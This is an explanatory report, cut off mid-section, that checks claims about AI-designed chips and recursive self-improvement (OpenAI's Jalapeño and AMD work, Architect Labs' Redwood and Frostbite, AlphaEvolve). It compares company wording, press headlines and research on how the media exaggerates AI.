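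OpenAI's posts about the Jalapeño chip describe the same project but differ in whether models or people do the work. In June 2026, the company wrote that its models had "accelerated" the chip's development. In August, it wrote that earlier models had "helped the team design" the chip, which makes people the designers. In November, OpenAI opened *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* by saying that its models "are quickly improving the chips that power AI." The next sentence mentions engineers who used the models, but a reader who stops after the opening line will not know they were involved.

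Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) goes further, describing the start-up's new processor design as "discovered, designed, and verified end-to-end by AI." TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that people selected 25 test programs and let the AI agents tune their designs on ten of them. Because the tests determine what counts as a better processor, choosing them was a substantial human contribution that the company's description omits.

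Architect Labs also used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to describe part of an earlier project, Redwood, an accelerator chip that speeds up the calculations in AI models. The company ran Qwen, an AI model from Alibaba, on a prototype of Redwood. Qwen then found ways to improve the chip's timing and its kernels, the small programs that carry out the main calculations.

Architect Labs described its AI-designed chip with varying degrees of caution. In its technical paper, published in Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, the company called the chip an early step toward recursive self-improvement. In its press release, it presented "recursive self-improvement" as already achieved and wrote that "the loop now closes on itself." Its chief executive, Ebrahim Hussain, told Business Insider that the work was still at a very early stage, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资*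 (2026).

The wording in the paper is the most accurate. Qwen's suggestions could help a later version of Redwood run Qwen faster, but they changed the hardware and its software, not Qwen itself. Another AI system, belonging to Architect Labs, had produced the original design. Because Qwen did not develop its own successor, this was not recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense, though it might qualify under OpenAI's broader definition.

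### Why developers and reporters use fiction

David Kirby, who studies how scientists work with filmmakers, suggests that fiction appeals to people who build technology because it shows audiences what a technology is for, and may lead them to want it, before anyone can make it. In a 2010 article in *Social Studies of Science*, he introduced the term "diegetic prototype" for a technology that exists only within a story but works there, and that characters use as if it were ordinary. One of his examples is the gesture-controlled computer in the 2002 film *Minority Report*. John Underkoffler, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out a consistent language of gestures for the actors and later co-founded a company that sold such systems.

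*Her* can serve the same purpose for voice assistants, because viewers have already seen one working on screen. The comparison is imperfect, since Underkoffler helped create the prototype he later developed, while Altman borrowed one from a film that ends badly for the user. Kirby's account explains why a developer would borrow from fiction, but it doesn't imply that the real product can do what the fictional one does.

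In a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim used the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for visions of the future that a society shares. American officials presented the state mainly as a regulator that would contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development. The two countries made different policies as a result. In a 2015 book, Jasanoff added that such visions must be collectively held, supported by institutions and performed in public.

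The launch of Stargate fits that description better than the name alone does. Altman and the heads of SoftBank and Oracle announced it at the White House beside President Donald Trump, and OpenAI promised $500 billion of investment, American leadership in AI and hundreds of thousands of jobs. The science-fiction name was decorative, since the argument relied on a national vision and made no use of the film's portal.

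Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal looked for recurring plots. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, based on more than 300 works of fiction and nonfiction, they found four hopes about intelligent machines, each paired with a fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose what makes them human |
| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: people are no longer needed |
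| Gratification: machines provide pleasure and company | Alienation: people lose interest in one another |
| Dominance: machines bring power over others | Uprising: machines take that power for themselves |

Altman's prediction that people will merge with machines fits the science-fiction theme of immortality, and a headline about an AI building its own successor fits obsolescence or uprising. But these themes are broad enough to fit almost any statement about powerful AI, so a match does not show that a speaker got an idea from fiction. Researchers have also influenced science fiction. I. J. Good, who wrote the 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, and Marvin Minsky both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

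### From the technical text to the headline

Anthropic's June 2026 report includes many careful qualifications, but some of them are far from the claims they qualify. Anthropic titled it *When AI builds itself* and conceded in the second paragraph that this has not happened. The opening gives the eightfold rise in code per engineer without a caveat, and Anthropic says only much later that the figure overstates the gain in productivity. The opening also uses 2021–2025 as the baseline, while the later passage uses 2024, before output began to climb.

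News outlets changed the claims further. Axios' headline, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, is cautious, but the article's first sentence drops "could" and "help" and says AI will soon "be able to advance itself without human involvement." HotHardware's headline, *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, presents a future possibility as a present fact. The article itself contradicts this headline, correctly reporting that Anthropic is "not there yet" and that the code figure is an overstatement.

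The Decoder's headline *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* attributes the claim to Anthropic but uses the larger of two figures. By Anthropic's measurement, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company put into use. The 90% figure, which Anthropic gave in a footnote, is an estimate by its leaders that includes scripts and experimental code. The Decoder's article explains the difference.

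Press reports omitted other footnotes entirely. HotHardware and The Decoder both reported that Claude made a small training program run 52 times as fast, but left out Anthropic's warning not to read this as a speedup of real training. The Decoder also reported that Claude picked a better next step than the researcher in 64% of the cases Anthropic examined, and explained that the researcher had taken a detour in all of them. It did not report the check in Anthropic's last footnote, which covered cases where the researcher had already chosen well. In those cases, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

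OpenAI's November post on chip design began from a plainer title, and its page summary used the modest phrase "AI-assisted chip design." The post covered several projects, including one with the chipmaker AMD. On PPA (power, performance and area), the models improved important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor by up to 14%, and AMD included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture. Headlines treated this result very differently:

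- Webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (2026) kept "up to" and ended its headline with "OpenAI says."
- Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, dropped "up to" and applied the figure to the whole design. The subheading kept some distance with the word "allegedly."
- 新浪网's *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026) announced that making chips with AI really works and that AI had done a year's work in five months.
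- 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026) gave the figures accurately in its text, but the headline above the article was that AI had begun to optimize its own "brain."
- 雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* told readers in its introduction that large models had formally taken over the early stage of processor design.

The words "up to" and "blocks" limit the claim. Suppose, for illustration, that the improved blocks made up a fifth of a chip's area and that each became 14% smaller. The whole chip would then shrink by 2.8%. If 14% was the best result and other blocks gained less, the chip would shrink by less than that. The "brain" headline contains a different error. AMD's graphics processor is not part of any particular model, so OpenAI's models did not alter themselves by improving it.

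Some headlines presented the results more cautiously than the company did. Architect Labs' summary of Frostbite compares it with "a modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU" and reports 4.59 times the performance per watt. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, added in the headline that the comparison CPU was an in-order core, a relatively simple type that runs instructions in the order they arrive, and that the tests were "pre-silicon," meaning nobody had yet made the chip. The subheading gave a lower figure, 3.83 times, for the 15 test programs the agents had not used for tuning. TechSpot's headline also ended with "startup claims."

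Coverage of Redwood varied just as much. The subtitle of Architect Labs' press release stated that Redwood "outperforms NVIDIA's Jetson," although the performance figures were projections for a chip that did not exist. 凤凰网 shortened the name of the rival product, Jetson Orin Nano, to "Orin," the name of a chip family that includes much faster models. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, attributed the claim to the company, named the exact product and explained that the claim "is based on a projection." Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, called the project "a prototype and a projection." Reporters could therefore write an accurate story from the material the company supplied.

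### How common the problem is

Content analyses, in which researchers code many articles by fixed rules, give a broader picture of AI news than a few headlines about three companies, which are too few to show how often the press exaggerates. In 2017 Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published a study of *The New York Times* from January 1986 to June 2016. They paid online workers to rate more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI. Coverage rose sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worries about losing control of AI had become more common in the last few years of the study period.

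For a 2018 Reuters Institute report, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen coded 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets had published in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources worked in industry, almost twice the share from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Reporters who rely this heavily on company announcements will tend to repeat their wording, although the researchers did not measure exaggeration directly.

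In a 2025 article in *Minds and Machines*, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund compared press coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. They used software to sort about 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles by the situation each sentence describes and AI's role in it. Coverage grew tenfold, and AI became more closely associated with danger. Their closer reading also suggested that the human qualities writers ascribed to AI had changed.

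Myra Cheng and colleagues provided the best evidence on headlines in a 2024 paper about a measure they call AnthroScore. It hides the name of a system in a sentence and asks a language model which words would fit the gap:

score = log(P_human / P_nonhuman)

Here P_human is the probability of a pronoun for a person, such as "she," and P_nonhuman is the probability of "it." A score of zero means both are equally likely, and a higher score means the sentence describes the system more like a person. In "Claude is building its successor," for instance, "she" could easily replace "Claude." Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to 15 years of research papers and to news articles that cited them. Scores in the papers rose over time, and headlines scored higher than the papers they covered, which suggests that some of the human-like language comes from researchers and that newsrooms add more.

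Exaggeration in health news often starts before a journalist sees the story. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues published a study in the *BMJ* that compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories that followed.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
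|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers beyond what the article gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause claimed from a mere correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The figures do not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, since press officers and reporters may both be inclined to exaggerate some findings. Rachel Adams and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, published in 2019, by editing health press releases before they went out. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases in the group assigned to better wording and in 52% of the others. Headlines matched the evidence in 60% of cases when the releases went out with accurate wording and in 32% when they did not, but press officers influenced which releases had accurate wording. Careful wording did not reduce coverage.

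Sumner's pattern fits Anthropic's title and Architect Labs' press release, but not the "brain" headline, which a newsroom added. AI announcements are also harder to check than health research. A university's press office summarizes an article that outside reviewers have usually read, while an AI company often writes the technical text, the summary and the press release itself.

### Does the wording change what readers believe?

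Experiments show that wording can affect readers, but they have mostly tested narrower beliefs than whether a singularity is coming. In a 2020 study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, some participants read a description of an AI as a tool used to make a picture, and others read a description of it as an agent that created the picture. The second group assigned less responsibility to the human artist. A headline that credits AI with designing a chip may similarly lead readers to assign less responsibility to the engineers.

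Trust seems harder to shift, and readers do not accept every description they are given. In a 2024 study by Nanna Inie and colleagues, 954 people read about fictitious AI products in either human-like or plain technical language. Overall, they were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like language. In a 2023 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 310 people read a short account of a chatbot's motives and then talked to it. Afterward, 88% of those who had read that it was caring agreed, but only 44% of those who had read that it was manipulative did.

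An accurate article may not fully undo the effect of a misleading headline. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested this in 2014 with articles on subjects other than AI. People who read factual articles remembered details that matched the headline better than details that contradicted it, but they still drew sound conclusions. When people read opinion pieces, a misleading headline also distorted their conclusions. By analogy, readers of HotHardware's article might more easily remember the claim that Claude is building its successor than the statement that it is "not there yet."

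The evidence on fiction is mostly correlational. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in a 2018 survey experiment that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but people choose which films they watch. In 2019, Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan asked 1,078 people in Britain about the eight hopes and fears. Only two, the hopes that AI will make life easier and that it will extend life, produced more excitement than concern. If company leaders use science fiction to win people over, they are using stories that make much of the public uneasy.

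## What did AI do in the chips announced as AI-designed?

In most chip projects that companies credited to AI in 2025 and 2026, AI models rewrote the code for circuits that engineers had already designed. The best-tested case is OpenAI's Jalapeño, a finished chip that contains circuits rewritten this way. The start-up Architect Labs gave AI much more of the work, but its performance figures predate manufacture.

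### The stages of making a chip

A modern chip has billions of transistors, far too many to draw by hand. Engineers describe the circuits in code and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the code into a layout. The work has nine stages:

1. Specification: Engineers decide what the chip must do, how fast, and with how much power.
2. Architecture: They divide the chip into large blocks, such as memories and calculating units, and decide how data moves between them.
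3. RTL: They write code at the register-transfer level, which describes what each circuit does at every tick of the chip's clock. The usual languages are Verilog and its successor SystemVerilog.
4. Verification: They check that the RTL does what the specification requires, by simulation and, where possible, by mathematical proof.
5. Synthesis: Software translates the RTL into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates.
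6. Placement and routing: Software arranges the cells on the chip and connects them with wires.
7. Tape-out: The team sends the finished layout to the factory.
8. Manufacture: The factory makes the first chips, which usually takes months.
9. Testing of finished silicon: Engineers switch the chips on, look for faults, and measure speed and power.

The stages overlap, and engineers often return to an earlier one to fix a problem. If the layout is too slow, they may rewrite some RTL. A fault that appears only in finished silicon can cost millions of dollars and delay the chip by months, so verification takes up much of the schedule. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes companies under pressure to shorten validation from years to months because of demand for AI chips.

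Chip designers used AI before they used language models. In 2020 and 2021, Synopsys and Cadence, the two largest makers of chip-design software, introduced tools that use machine learning to choose settings for synthesis and layout. Google's AlphaChip, whose results other researchers dispute, places large blocks at stage 6. Language models brought AI into stage 3 because they can write RTL.

Rewriting RTL suits these models because software can check the result. An equivalence checker tries to prove that the new circuit gives the same outputs as the old one for every input. Testing every input would usually take too long. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion pairs a second. After the equivalence check, synthesis software can estimate the new circuit's area and power. A model can therefore try thousands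 of variations without an engineer judging each one.

The estimates become more reliable at later stages. A saving that appears after synthesis can shrink during layout, when wires also take up space. Engineers can measure the actual speed and power only on a finished chip.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, in a white paper by Alexander Novikov and colleagues. It improves programs by a process similar to selective breeding. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

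1. It picks some earlier programs from a database, with their scores, and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code. In the 2025 version, the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many ideas quickly, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluation function runs the changed program. Easy tests come first, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
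4. Promising programs go into the database, which keeps a varied collection so that the search does not get stuck on one approach.

The method works only where people can write an automatic test of success, a limitation that Novikov and colleagues acknowledge.

AI's contribution to chip design was small. Google's engineers asked AlphaEvolve to reduce the area and power of an already highly optimized arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit of a TPU, Google's AI chip. AlphaEvolve found a simple change to the Verilog code that removed unnecessary bits. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, for example, would have unnecessary bits if its output were 12 bits wide. The sum is at most 510, which fits in 9 bits, so the output would have three more than it needs. TPU designers confirmed that AlphaEvolve's change was correct and included it in an upcoming chip.

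However, the white paper also reports that synthesis software had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would have had it anyway. AlphaEvolve found it earlier, in the source code, which can help engineers but does not make the chip smaller. This result shows that a language model could safely edit production RTL, but it is not evidence that the model made a better TPU.

AlphaEvolve had larger effects on software that runs on Google's existing chips. One task was to assign jobs to machines in data centers. A machine that runs out of memory cannot take another job even if half its processors are idle, and engineers call the idle part stranded. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for scoring each machine that could take a job:

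score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more than 2 otherwise, so the formula penalizes machines on which the job would use a much larger share of one free resource than of the other.

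Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.25 and the score is −2.5. Machine B has 4 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so c is 0.5, m is 0.125 and the score is about −4.9. The scheduler chooses machine A. On machine B, the job would have left 28 gigabytes of memory with only 2 processors to use it.

Google tested the formula in a simulator built on records of past jobs, then put it into use. It recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources and had been running for more than a year when Google announced it. Engineers preferred it to a neural-network solution partly because they could read it and predict what it would do.

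AlphaEvolve also worked on the kernels that do an AI model's main calculations. For a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, it found a better rule for dividing large matrices into pieces that fit the chip. It tuned the rule on half of a collection of real matrix sizes, and researchers kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the engineers' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

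The 23% speedup cut total training time by only 1% because this kernel accounted for a small share of that time. A task that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a total saving of 1% implies that the kernel took up roughly 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%.

In another test, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for FlashAttention, a standard method of computing part of a language model, by 32% on graphics processors. That figure applies to one configuration of one model. The scheduling and training results are stronger evidence because Google measured them in its normal operations. AlphaEvolve helped train the Gemini models it depends on, but Novikov and colleagues wrote that the gains were moderate and the feedback loop took months.

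### Jalapeño and the nine months

Jalapeño is a chip for inference, or running finished AI models to answer users, not for training new ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design with some help from the chipmaker Broadcom. Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and supplied networking technology, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on boards and racks.

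When OpenAI announced the chip in June 2026, it said the project had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. It believed this was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. In a summary at the top of the announcement, OpenAI described the same nine months as "from design to production," a larger claim because production comes after tape-out.

The nine months also leave out earlier work. In October 2025, when OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership, Sam Altman said that the two companies had been designing a chip together for about 18 months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis who visited OpenAI's laboratories, put the start of design work in the middle of 2024 and counted about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. The dates fit together roughly as follows:

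| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | OpenAI and Broadcom begin working together, by Altman's account |
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and design work begin, according to SemiAnalysis |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI starts to use its model GPT-4o on the design |
| Around fall 2025 | Tape-out, if the 16 months are right |
| June 2026 | First chips run AI models in the laboratory |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes benchmark results |
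| End of 2026 | Planned start of use in data centers |

Nine months before a tape-out in the fall of 2025 is the start of that year. The nine-month figure is therefore compatible with the longer ones if "initial design" means the start of detailed work, after some months of hiring and planning. Sixteen months is still very fast, as Shan and colleagues say.

Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* points out that after tape-out, a company still has to test the silicon, raise the yield (the share of chips that work), build complete systems and finish the software. The first use is planned for more than two and a half years after the joint work began.

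How much of the speed came from AI is unknown. OpenAI credited the speed to close cooperation between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's expertise, and its own models. It had no similar project without AI for comparison. A team designing a chip for one kind of work with an experienced partner could be fast even without AI.

### What the models changed in Jalapeño

The evidence about particular circuits is better. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes OpenAI's Brockman describing the method in an October 2025 podcast: "You take components that humans have already optimized and just pour compute into it." He spoke of "massive area reductions," but also said that human designers could have found all the changes and that the company's experts often had the same ideas far down their lists.

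OpenAI gave figures in November 2026, which 凤凰网 reported in detail. GPT-4o redesigned adders, multipliers and circuits that convert between number formats. These circuits were in vector units, which work on lists of numbers, and matrix units, which do the large multiplications that take up most of a language model's running time. One new multiplier needed about 15% less standard-cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder also needed about 15% less area, with no change in speed.

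OpenAI estimates that the models' changes together reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. Standard cells make up a chip's logic but not its large memories, so the whole chip shrank by a smaller percentage. The reductions still let OpenAI fit more computing power into the same space.

OpenAI also reported that tests of the finished silicon had confirmed the improvements. Such tests can show that a circuit works correctly at the intended speed. But the 13% and 10% figures compare two designs, and nobody manufactured a version of Jalapeño with the old circuits, so the tests could not measure the saving directly.

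The AI-written circuits with the best evidence behind them came from GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024 and was far weaker than the models of late 2026. Circuits written by newer models have not had time to be made into chips, so hardware evidence is a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

### The August 2026 benchmark

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the Jalapeño chip with Nvidia systems on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures how a system serves requests to an AI model. The benchmark counts tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI divided the results by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for the Nvidia chips. The last column of the table reverses that division to show results per chip.

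| AI model | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kilowatt | Nvidia, tokens per second per kilowatt | Jalapeño's advantage per watt | Jalapeño's output per chip relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 times | 1.1 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 times | 0.8 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 times | 0.8 times |

Jalapeño clearly did more work per watt than the Nvidia hardware on all three models, but the Nvidia hardware did more per chip on two of them. OpenAI argues that power is the better basis for comparison, which is reasonable for a company whose data centers have a limited electricity supply. A company short of chips or space might prefer to compare performance per chip. Rated power also only approximates actual consumption, since Jalapeño drew no more than 550 watts in these tests. Comparing actual consumption would require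 the same measurement for Nvidia's chips.

Jalapeño also completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast as the comparison systems. The largest reported advantage, 104-fold on DeepSeek R1, describes an extreme case. OpenAI compared the two systems' total output at the fastest pace at which the Nvidia system could produce tokens for a single user, where that system's total output is very low.

The benchmark tests the whole Jalapeño chip and its software, so it does not isolate AI's contribution. OpenAI attributes the results mainly to an architecture that keeps data close to where the chip uses it and reduces waiting between the stages of a request. The company's engineers planned the chip, memory and network together for language models. A fair test of AI's contribution to the design would compare Jalapeño with an otherwise identical chip without the AI's changes.

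OpenAI's models also helped to program the finished chip. Engineers using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, got three additional AI models running well on Jalapeño within two months. In selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. OpenAI notes that these figures do not apply to the full model. They at least compare AI and human work directly, on the same task and hardware, although OpenAI chose which parts to report.

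### Rewriting RTL for AMD

OpenAI used a similar method, with newer models, on blocks of AMD's next flagship graphics processor. AMD's engineers had already optimized these blocks. By 凤凰网's account, the work went roughly like this:

1. The model reads the SystemVerilog code for a block and looks for better ways to arrange its calculations, control logic and movement of data.
2. It rewrites the code.
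3. Synopsys software checks that the new version still does the same thing as the old one.
4. Synopsys software estimates the new version's PPA, and the model weighs the trade-offs among power, performance and area.

Hardware designers get slower and less clear feedback than ordinary programmers do. According to Futurum Group, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, told a Synopsys forum that hardware design is much less straightforward than the loop of writing, compiling and testing code.

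The best result, the 14% gain in PPA, is ambiguous because there is no standard way to combine power, performance and area into a single percentage. Suppose a new circuit is 5% faster, uses 4% less power and takes up 4% less area. Dividing speed by the product of power and area gives 1.05 ÷ (0.96 × 0.96), or about 1.14, which could be called a 14% gain in PPA even though no single quantity improved by more than 5%. A circuit that was 14% smaller, with the same speed and power use, could be described the same way.

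OpenAI estimated that the work took under five months instead of the usual year or so, which would mean these blocks were designed about 2.4 times as fast as normal. But the estimate compares the work with an expected schedule, and the blocks are only one part of the project. Architecture, whole-chip verification, layout and manufacture still take their usual time unless AI speeds them up too.

AMD included some of the changes in the design it sent for manufacture and has put others into its design files for later versions. It also checked changes to important blocks of its next flagship central processor, where the gains were under 10%. AMD's decision to use the changes is good evidence that they are correct and worthwhile, since a faulty circuit would cost it a great deal. But neither company has reported measurements from finished chips with these changes, so the power and speed gains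 remain estimates.

### Tests on open-source processors

Outsiders can't easily repeat company projects because the original designs are secret, so OpenAI also tested its models on two open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. A core is the part of a processor that runs instructions. Both cores use RISC-V, a free standard that defines those instructions. OpenAI asked the models to make an existing core do more work per second by editing its RTL, and to write the RTL for a whole core from a written specification.

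Each run in the main comparison could use up to about 112,000 tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, had the highest average score on the editing task for both cores. On PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version. The tests covered five models and 9,881 scored runs, so a few lucky attempts are unlikely to explain the ranking.

All five models scored higher when they wrote a core from scratch than when they edited an existing one. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged over 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex, on a standardized scale. OpenAI pointed out that a model starting from a specification can leave out features of the original, such as performance counters and some extra instructions, and that a simpler core is easier to make fast. The higher scores therefore don't show that designing a processor is easier for AI than improving one.

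The choice of cores also matters. PicoRV32's creator designed it to be small, and it typically needs about four clock cycles per instruction, so there is plenty of room to make it faster if it can also get larger. OpenAI said that future tests need limits on area, stricter requirements for features, and timing checks after layout. The tests show that newer models are better at writing RTL, but they provide little evidence of how the models would do on a large commercial processor.

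OpenAI and Synopsys are also working on a more specialized model. In October, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that the model would operate EDA tools itself. If it works, AI could take part in synthesis, layout and verification as well as writing RTL. The partnership is a plan, with no results to assess.

### Redwood

Architect Labs claimed to have automated much more of the process than OpenAI had. In August 2026 it announced Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models on devices such as robots. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company's AI system then wrote the RTL, verified it and produced the chip's basic software in under two weeks.

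The specification was a large contribution. Architect Labs later described Redwood as a test of what its system could do "given an architecture." People had therefore completed stages 1 and 2, including the main decisions about how the chip would work. The two weeks covered stages 3 and 4 and the software, but not manufacture.

Redwood runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a general-purpose chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a file. A design that runs AI models on an FPGA works, at least for those models, and this is a much tougher test than a short simulation. But a design is normally slower and uses more power on an FPGA than on a chip made for it, so Architect Labs had to project the figures behind its claim to beat Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, which is on sale.

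### Frostbite

With Frostbite, a general-purpose processor design that Architect Labs announced in November 2026, AI agents chose the architecture too. The design is based on interaction nets, a model of computation that the computer scientist Yves Lafont introduced in 1990. An ordinary program is a list of instructions that may all read and change the same memory, so the processor has to detect which instructions depend on one another as it runs. An interaction net represents the program as a graph and computes by replacing connected pairs of nodes. Each replacement affects only a small part of the graph, so the processor can do many at once, in any order, and get the same result.

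Architect Labs gives the example of placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none attacks another. The search takes 3,183 replacements when written as an interaction net. The longest chain of replacements that must happen one after another has 262 steps, so on average about 12 replacements can happen at once, without anyone rewriting the program to divide up the work.

The agents read research papers, compared ideas using simple Python models, and wrote a 141-page description of one architecture. Many of its estimates were far off, and Architect Labs deleted the document once the first RTL was ready. The agents then revised the instruction set, the compiler (which translates programs for the processor), the RTL and the layout together, and produced a final layout file of the kind sent to a factory.

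The company says the design had "zero architectural priors," meaning nobody told the agents what kind of processor to build. People still chose the test programs, and the agents drew on decades of published research. "Discovered" is a fair word for some details of the hardware, but its central idea, interaction nets, already existed.

The ten programs open to tuning included matrix multiplication and sorting, and Architect Labs held back the other fifteen until the end. Frostbite's performance per watt fell from 4.59 times the reference core's on all 25 programs to 3.83 times on the held-out ones, as Downing reported. If both figures are averages, simple arithmetic shows how well Frostbite did on the ten programs it was tuned for:

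(25 × 4.59 − 15 × 3.83) ÷ 10 = 5.73

The geometric mean, which is common for ratios, is about 6.0. The advantage on new programs was therefore about a third smaller than on the programs the agents had practiced on. The difference may be due partly to tuning and partly to the two groups having different proportions of each kind of work. The lower figure is the better estimate of how Frostbite would perform on other software. It is still a large gain, and holding programs back was good practice.

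The test has two limits besides the lack of a real chip to measure. The company made some of the test programs 64 times smaller than their standard versions to keep the experiments manageable, and smaller programs may suit Frostbite better because it relies on small memories near its calculating circuits. The reference was also an in-order core, which does not rearrange instructions to save time as the fastest processors in computers and phones do, so the test does not show that Frostbite would be faster than those processors. However, in-order cores often use less energy for the same work, so the comparison favors Frostbite less on performance per watt than on speed.

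Frostbite also has its own instruction set, so programs built for today's processors would not run on it without translation. New processor designs have often failed commercially for that reason, even when they were efficient.

### The claims side by side

| Claim | Stage | Human contribution | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit | RTL | Wrote the original circuit and checked the change | Verification before manufacture; synthesis software found the same saving |
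| AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources | Software for existing machines | Defined the problem and built the simulator | Measured in normal operation |
| AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Software for existing chips | Wrote the original kernel and the scoring test | Held-out matrix sizes, then normal operation |
| Jalapeño reached tape-out in nine months | Initial design to tape-out | OpenAI's architecture and Broadcom's implementation, after earlier joint work | Dates only, with no similar project for comparison |
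| AI cut standard-cell area by 13% and 10% in Jalapeño's compute units | RTL, with area estimated after synthesis | Designed the original circuits | Comparison of designs; the new circuits work in finished silicon |
| Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia systems | Finished silicon | Designed the architecture and the full system | Public benchmark, which does not isolate AI's part |
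| OpenAI's models improved AMD blocks by up to 14% in PPA | RTL | Designed and optimized the original blocks | EDA software; no results from finished silicon |
| GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at improving two RISC-V cores | RTL | Wrote the original cores and the scoring rules | Automatic scoring, without limits on area |
| Redwood beats Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano | RTL, verification and software | Two architects wrote the specification | Works on an FPGA; performance is a projection |
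| Frostbite has 4.59 times the performance per watt of a reference core, or 3.83 times on programs without AI tuning | Architecture to final layout | Chose the 25 test programs | Tests before manufacture, against an in-order core |

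## Why is Google's chip-placement result disputed?

AlphaChip, Google's system for arranging the large blocks on a chip, has had years of outside testing, unlike the newer projects. In 2020 its developers announced that it matched or beat human experts, and Google says it has used the layouts in several generations of TPUs. Outside researchers who ran the released code found that commercial software and a search method from the 1980s usually did better with far less computing. Both findings could be true, because Google's evidence comes mainly from secret TPU blocks, while the outside researchers used public designs.

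### How AlphaChip places blocks

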